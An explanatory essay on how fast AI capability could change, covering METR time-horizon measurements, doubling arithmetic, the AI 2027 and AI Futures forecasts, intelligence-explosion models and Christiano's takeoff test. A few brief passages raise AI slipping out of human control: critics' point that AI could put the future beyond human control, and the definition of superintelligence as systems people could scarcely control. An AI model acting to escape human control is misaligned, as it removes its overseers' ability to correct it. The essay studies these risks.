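# How fast AI capability could change over months or days, and whether there will be a single AGI moment

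## What is meant by a capability transition, its speed and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work, though writers differ on how capable it must be. A capability transition is a move from one level of AI ability to a much higher one, such as from a system that assists researchers to one that replaces them. People have long asked how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. The question matters more now that the companies that build the most capable systems use them to help build the next ones.

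Suppose AI improves as much over the next twelve months as it did over the previous several years. Two people who agree on that growth rate can still disagree about which day AGI arrived, or whether anybody could name one, because they may be dating different events or holding AI to different standards.

### Three clocks

A capability arrives first inside a laboratory, then in a released product, and later in the work of people who rely on it. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and designed it for jobs such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo. OpenAI's staff must have had the model before that date. An investment bank may want to test the model on old deals and settle who answers for its errors before accepting a valuation from it, which could plausibly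 take until 2028. The same capability would then have three arrival dates, the last more than a year after the second.

AI developers can have internal models that are more capable than their public ones, and this gap affects estimates of speed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data covered three internal models better than any the public had seen. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models rule out one reading of the public data, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. METR's best-known chart plots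 each model by its release date, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

Evidence about the third clock concerns trust and organisation more than ability. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range in May 2026, the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI.

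### Several definitions of AGI, and the meaning of takeoff

The press and the industry use "AGI" for at least three different levels of capability. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes it as "machines capable of doing most of what a skilled human can do". Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines it as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speaks of AI that surpasses "almost all humans at almost everything". MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) quotes this phrase alongside the finding that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

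These definitions differ in what they measure as well as in how demanding they are. A system could do most of what a skilled accountant does and still replace few accountants, because the job may depend on the remaining tasks. Amodei's phrase compares the system with nearly everyone rather than with a typical skilled person. The choice of definition matters because AI abilities do not improve in step, and METR describes them as "jagged" relative to human ones. If they did improve in step, a system would meet all the definitions in quick succession, and the choice would matter little.

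Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and its length is the takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard classes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or longer. Later writers use "fast" more loosely. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies "fast takeoff" to the AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, the software tasks that AI can complete alone grow from months of human work in late 2026 to more than a year's worth by the end of 2027. Growth that takes a year belongs in Bostrom's moderate class. Much of the present dispute is also about takeoffs within that class, which can last three months or five years, a large difference for anyone who has to prepare.

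### How METR measures progress

Most arguments about speed lean on one measurement. Researchers at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates human time to the agent's chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

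p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β), so a shallow curve puts a wide gap between the two.

On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is almost eleven times as long as the 80% horizon, and the same curve would put the 90% horizon near seven minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph built on 50% success doesn't measure reliability. METR answers in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would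 require many more tasks, all of them very short. Marcus's objection therefore applies more to the horizon's length than to its growth rate, since a stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon that has so far lengthened at about the same pace.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor; someone who already knows the project would often be quicker. It is not how long the system works alone, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't succeed at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and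 a program can score them.

Published time horizons have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval on the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR estimated roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used.

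The reason is the task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January. It has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly all the hard tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit lies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

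AI may handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, which further limits any claim about speed. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that Google and OpenAI have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the extrapolations. Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure the tasks, since an expert may need as little as a tenth of the time a newcomer does, but that cannot account for all of it.

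The other limit is that the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. On Lee's figures, the leading models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the speed measured in 2023 and 2024 was probably due to the uneven scale. The later climb from 40 minutes to several hours is more impressive for the same reason.

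### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, or 2^(365/d) if d is in days. The yearly factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, 8 for 4 months, and about 17 for 89 days. All three doubling times come from METR, but they cover different periods and sets of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the four-month figure as a possible acceleration.

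| Published reading of the 50% horizon | Period | Doubling time | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3x |
| METR, July 2025 | 2024 | about 4 months | 8x |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Small differences in doubling time make large differences in annual growth. METR's full series since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, and that rounding alone lowers the annual growth factor from 3.6 to 3.3. For the trend since 2023, the confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to nearly elevenfold growth a year at one end and less than fivefold at the other. The 89-day figure, which implies about seventeenfold growth a year, is less certain still. On METR's older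 suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year, so much of the difference comes from changes in the tasks and the models included. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements.

If the 89-day doubling time is right and the trend holds, the next year would bring about as many doublings as 29 months at the older seven-month rate.

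A doubling time can also be used to convert a gap in ability into a delay. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, which is a delay of two years at the seven-month rate and ten months at the 89-day rate. Differences between fields are larger. METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a lag of three to four years at the slower rate and 16 to 19 months at the faster one, if both fields keep the same pace. Faster growth therefore brings the possible dates of AGI closer together but does not reduce them to a single date.

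### Exponential and superexponential growth

The doubling time is constant in exponential growth and keeps shrinking in superexponential growth. Every quantity in the table starts at 1. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Month | Exponential, doubling every 4 months | Exponential, doubling every 89 days | Superexponential |
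|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| 16 | 16 | 44 | 148 |
| 20 | 32 | 114 | no finite value |

The superexponential column breaks down at month 20 because each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before (4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on), so infinitely many doublings would fit into 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit must slow the growth before then. Some writers use "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this mathematical form, while others use it for any self-sustaining acceleration.

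The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart from a year's total alone. In the twelve-month row, the last two columns both show seventeenfold growth, but four months later one figure is more than three times the other. METR compared the curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is superexponential. Most of the recent models came out too late to be included in that test. The shorter doubling times in METR's later windows could be early signs of superexponential growth or of a single step up to a faster exponential, and the change in tasks makes the windows harder to compare.

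A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A steady gain in points therefore means exponential growth in task length. A gain of fifteen points in a year would be three doublings, making tasks 8 times as long. "Twice as fast" on such an index would mean thirty points in a year, making tasks 64 times as long, not 16. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

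### Three positions

One group of forecasters expects AI that automates AI research to compress the transition into months or even days. A second group expects growth that may be just as steep, but with different abilities arriving at different times, so that no single moment marks the arrival of AGI. A third group expects a gradual transition, whatever the laboratories achieve, because firms, workers and governments will adopt AI slowly and unevenly. The first group looks mostly at how fast laboratories improve AI and the third at how fast people put it to use, so a sudden change in capability could occur alongside a gradual change in use. The two groups directly disagree where the third holds that slow contact with the real world also limits how fast laboratories can improve their systems.

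## The case for a transition within months or days

Forecasters who expect a sudden transition start from one kind of work, AI research itself. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research and development.
2. Better AI systems do it better and faster, and a company can run many copies of each.
3. The gain in research effort outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
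4. No other input, such as computing power, data or the time that experiments take, stops the process.

If all four premises are true, every improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, and advances that would take human researchers decades could fit into a year or less. Whether progress speeds up depends on the premise about difficulty. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort, AI still helps build better AI, but each round takes longer.

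### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly relies on the machines being able to repeat the process. The conclusion also holds only if later machines are not much harder to design than early ones.

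Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave a reason to expect a fast transition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations faster than brains to outpace people by a similar margin. He wondered what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first such machine appeared.

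Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2001 work Ord cites for the term "recursive self-improvement", predicted the shortest timescale. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he predicted that one system's ability would jump over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that when a system's intelligence feeds back into its own design, the gains should either fade quickly or accelerate rapidly. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

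Bostrom put the same idea into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort spent improving it, and R is the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises with I. I then grows exponentially if R stays constant, and faster than exponentially if R falls. A takeoff within days requires R to be very low at about the human level. Bostrom described how this might happen if developers lacked only one key insight when computers were already powerful enough to run a far better mind. Finding that insight would put the unused computing power to use all at once.

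Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly imagined a program that already has the computers it needs and improves by rewriting its own code. Each round of improvement then takes only as long as the program needs to work out the changes. Today's leading systems instead require long training runs, and most forecasters who study them describe a transition that takes months.

The idea stayed theoretical for half a century. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several companies that now work on self-improving AI, including Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI improving AI, even if the gains soon fizzle out. Signs of it are therefore weaker evidence for a rapid transition than signs of an intelligence explosion would be.

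### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. This is one of many possible scenarios. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs adopt in it, because an AI's exact goals are very hard to predict.

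Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the numbers behind the story in a companion document, *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. They then estimate how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and divide that time by the speed-up they expect from AI.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Speed-up of software progress | Median date (80% interval) |
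|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5x | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25x | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | none | 2,000x | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

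A superhuman coder is defined as an AI system that a company could use to run thirty times as many agents as it has researchers on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, and artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

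Kokotajlo and Lifland based the human-only times on separate cases. For the step from coder to researcher, they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They gave a 25% chance that the missing skills would require new training environments but no extra computing power, which would take people about two years. They assigned the other 60% to harder cases, in which the training needs much more computing power or scientists have to solve a new problem. Each of these would take about five years.

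The speed-ups are also judgments. Superhuman coders might write code about 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall speed-up at only 5 times, because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. Their figure of 25 times for the superhuman researcher relies most on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

Four years of human work takes about ten months at 5 times the speed and about two months at 25 times. A simulation that gradually raises the speed-up from 5 to 25 times gives a median of just under four months for this step. Four outside forecasters at FutureSearch estimated about six and a half months. Later steps involve far more work but also far larger speed-ups. At 2,000 times the human pace, 95 years of research takes 17 days.

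The three median estimates for humans working alone add up to 118 years, which the forecast reduces to about thirteen months by assuming speed-ups. Halving every speed-up would double that time. The result therefore depends heavily on speed-ups that nobody had observed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from three months after the superhuman coder to beyond the end of the century.

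### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. Isshiki reports in the Japanese article *AGI in 2031, ASI in 2034?* that the model's central dates are May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. Isshiki attributes the later dates to physical limits that the model includes, such as power shortages, slow data-centre construction and scarce chips.

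An automated coder is a system so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median up to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The group had used METR's time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, but could not say which horizon, if any, such a system would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they estimate how quickly the amount above 1 doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat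 more confident. At that point, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

### The update of 10 November 2026

The dates moved again within three months. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 2^0.8, the factor for an 80% share of a doubling if the causes multiply (if they add, it is 1.8). METR would not have been surprised by any total speedup from 1.3 to 3, which with the same 80% share gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4.

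Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The 1.7 figure also puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the takeoff forecast, for example, a hundredfold gain in coding speed produced only a fivefold gain in progress.

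All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival here as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will exist before 2028. TED-AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though the authors call for such a slowdown.

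They used six methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | What it uses | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
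| Uplift per ECI point | How fast the research benefit of each extra ECI point is growing | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | A software feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match the 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so their dates may be too late. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the labour-uplift date too early.

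The earliest date, the February median, needs the most care because it comes from simulated histories that the old model treated as very unlikely. It was calculated by keeping the old model's settings and discarding every history that did not match an acceleration of 1.7x in November 2026. In most of the remaining histories, AI already had strong research taste by September 2026, typically about equal to a median human researcher's. Also requiring a match to an acceleration of only 1.2x in May 2026 gives a later date, because it removes many of the histories in which AI's contribution grows fastest.

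The six methods share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the filtered model. The labour-uplift method and one version of the ECI method use the same chart of staff reports. The automation figures come from Anthropic, which is also the subject of the METR report that prompted the update. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or METR has misjudged AI's part in it, several of the dates would move together. Outsiders can't easily check either possibility, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

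Lifland and colleagues are not sure why their model was wrong. In an analysis they call highly preliminary, they consider errors in its parameter values and in its structure. One possible explanation concerns coding by AI systems just short of the automated-coder milestone. A related clue comes from their ECI method, which implies that, if METR is right, each extra ECI point has recently added more to AI's usefulness in research than earlier points did. A forecast that assumed a steadier relation would have missed this change.

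In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now believes much more strongly that AI will soon fully automate AI research. His view has shifted only moderately on whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A doubling of the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power is evidence against economists who expected tight limits from the start, but Davidson thinks such limits could still appear later. He also attributes part of the recent speed-up to AI progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

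The dates are sensitive to how quickly AI acquires research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures approach by splitting that skill in two. One part is judging whether a small experiment will work at a large scale, which AI can practise because the result of the large run shows whether the judgement was right. The other is judging whether a better score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures approach, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. *AI Takeoff* keeps that rate for judging scale but cuts it to half a standard deviation for judging value, which moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, so the comparison doesn't establish the date, but it shows that slower progress in one hard-to-measure skill can delay the forecast by twenty months.

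Other people who follow the field closely also think a transition within about a year is possible, though their confidence varies. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

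### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines how fast AI would improve after AI research is fully automated, a separate question from when that would happen. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips typically take years to manufacture and install.

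Chan and colleagues take large effects seriously because they estimate that the automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the small units of text that a language model produces) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could produce the work of 20 million researchers each day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers at today's leading companies. The estimate depends on expert-level AI costing about as much to run as current systems.

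Whether so many researchers would keep speeding up progress depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues use historical estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and model growth under full automation as

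(1/A) dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where A is software quality, c is a constant, λ reflects how much extra labour adds to progress, β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

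and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of advances at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The same arithmetic can produce a transition within days. If the formula kept holding, software quality would be doubling about once a day some six weeks after the seventeen-month mark. Chan and colleagues don't forecast this, and they caution that the formula eventually breaks down because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Economists have tested such formulas on much slower growth, of a few percent a year.

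The paper acknowledges uncertainty even over the shorter period. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. The historical estimates may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and may have caused some of the progress. They may also be too low, because most leave out improvements to models after their main training run.

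The evidence on other limits is thinner. If useful experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments do need this. They also have no measurements of which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can last three months or more, would matter.

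They conclude that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion exists and fits the evidence so far. They think AI does not yet contribute enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, because nobody can estimate r well without those figures. Davidson is a co-author, so the paper and his toy model are not fully independent sources of support.

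### What the case depends on

The case for a transition within months relies on these premises:

- METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and of AI's share in it, is roughly right, and the speed-up will last.
- AI's research taste improves quickly, including on questions whose answers are hard to check.
- AI can take over nearly all of AI research, so that tasks only people can do don't set the pace.
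- Once it has, research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.
- Existing computing power and data are enough for the experiments and training that further progress needs.
- Developers can improve their systems repeatedly without waiting months for each new training run.
- No company or government deliberately slows the process by much.

A transition within days also requires a full round of improvement to take hours or less.

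## The case that steep growth leaves no single AGI moment

AI could improve as fast as these forecasts suggest without AGI arriving on any particular day. Some people who hold this view expect superintelligence within a few years, but they expect many systems to come between today's AI and AI far beyond human ability.

### Altman's smooth curve

The best-known statement of this view is *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued that progress follows one smooth curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". "Singularity" is an old name for a time when technology changes faster than people can follow or foresee. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term in a 2005 book, where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people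 and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

Exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. If AI's score doubles every four months, then on any date, the score a year later is eight times as high and the score a year earlier is one-eighth as high. The date at which a chart seems to bend sharply upwards depends on the scale of its axes.

This reasoning depends on a constant doubling time. When the doubling time shrinks, some dates stand out, such as month 20 in the earlier example of superexponential growth, where the formula breaks down. That curve is also smooth until then, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out a recognisable date. Altman gave reasons to expect a shrinking doubling time. He called AI's present help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he noted that fitting a decade of research into a year or a month would change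 the rate of progress.

Altman also argues that people soon get used to what AI can do and ask for more. They go from being amazed that AI can write a good paragraph to wondering when it will write a good novel, or from being amazed by a medical diagnosis to wondering about cures. He asked readers to remember how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with how the five years had felt. Getting used to AI in this way could explain why nobody would celebrate an arrival date even if AI crossed an important line. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, since a person who had missed those five years would see a large jump.

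He also expected abilities to arrive in sequence. He wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems with novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. On that schedule, AGI would arrive later under a definition that includes physical work than under one that covers only work at a computer.

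Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was that it would not. He was objecting to the word "gentle" and did not dispute that the curve would be smooth. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, how a curve can be smooth without being gentle. Points a millimetre apart on the face of Mount Everest are at almost the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was describing a model by Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Somebody could date AGI to the 20%, 50% or 100% mark, and nothing about the slope favours one of them.

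### A test based on world output

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what its developers intend, and while at OpenAI he helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he proposed a checkable test, under which takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts lists this test alongside Bostrom's classes.

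In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year. It now grows at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any previous economic growth in history, and still faster growth would follow it.

Take two imaginary economies that both double in their fifth year:

| Year | Growth in economy A | Growth in economy B |
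|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4% |
| 2 | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 8% |
| Size after four years | 2.04 times the start | 1.25 times the start |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Economy A has a slow takeoff and economy B a fast one. For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, the year in which B doubles would also complete a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

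Christiano expected something like economy A because a weaker version of a technology is usually easier to build than a stronger one, and weaker AI would still be very useful. Somebody would therefore build the weaker version first, and it would start to transform the economy before the stronger version existed. He thought AI capable of producing perhaps 50% annual growth would come before AI capable of producing 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. On this view, a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because its large effects start before the most powerful systems arrive.

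Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. Critics also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human ones but who have produced almost no technology. If early AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use until a small improvement made it enormously powerful. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI developers work to make every system useful. His argument would fail if a single missing insight separated useless AI from powerful AI, as in Bostrom's fast scenario, but he saw no reason to expect that.

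The prospect of recursive self-improvement did not change his mind either. He argued that weaker AI could also help improve AI, only more slowly, so the feedback would build up over several generations of systems. So far he has been roughly right about this. AI now appears to speed up research at Anthropic, according to METR, although it cannot yet do that research without people.

The test is a flawed measure of how fast AI capability changes because it tracks the economy. Some critics argued that AI could put the future beyond human control before it showed up in world output. A sudden jump in capability could also count as a slow takeoff under the test, for example if a laboratory built superintelligence in 2027 but firms took a decade to use it fully. In a later exchange, Christiano gave slow takeoff a 70% chance by this test, while Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it 30%.

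### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano now expects much faster progress than he used to. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 but was speaking for himself.

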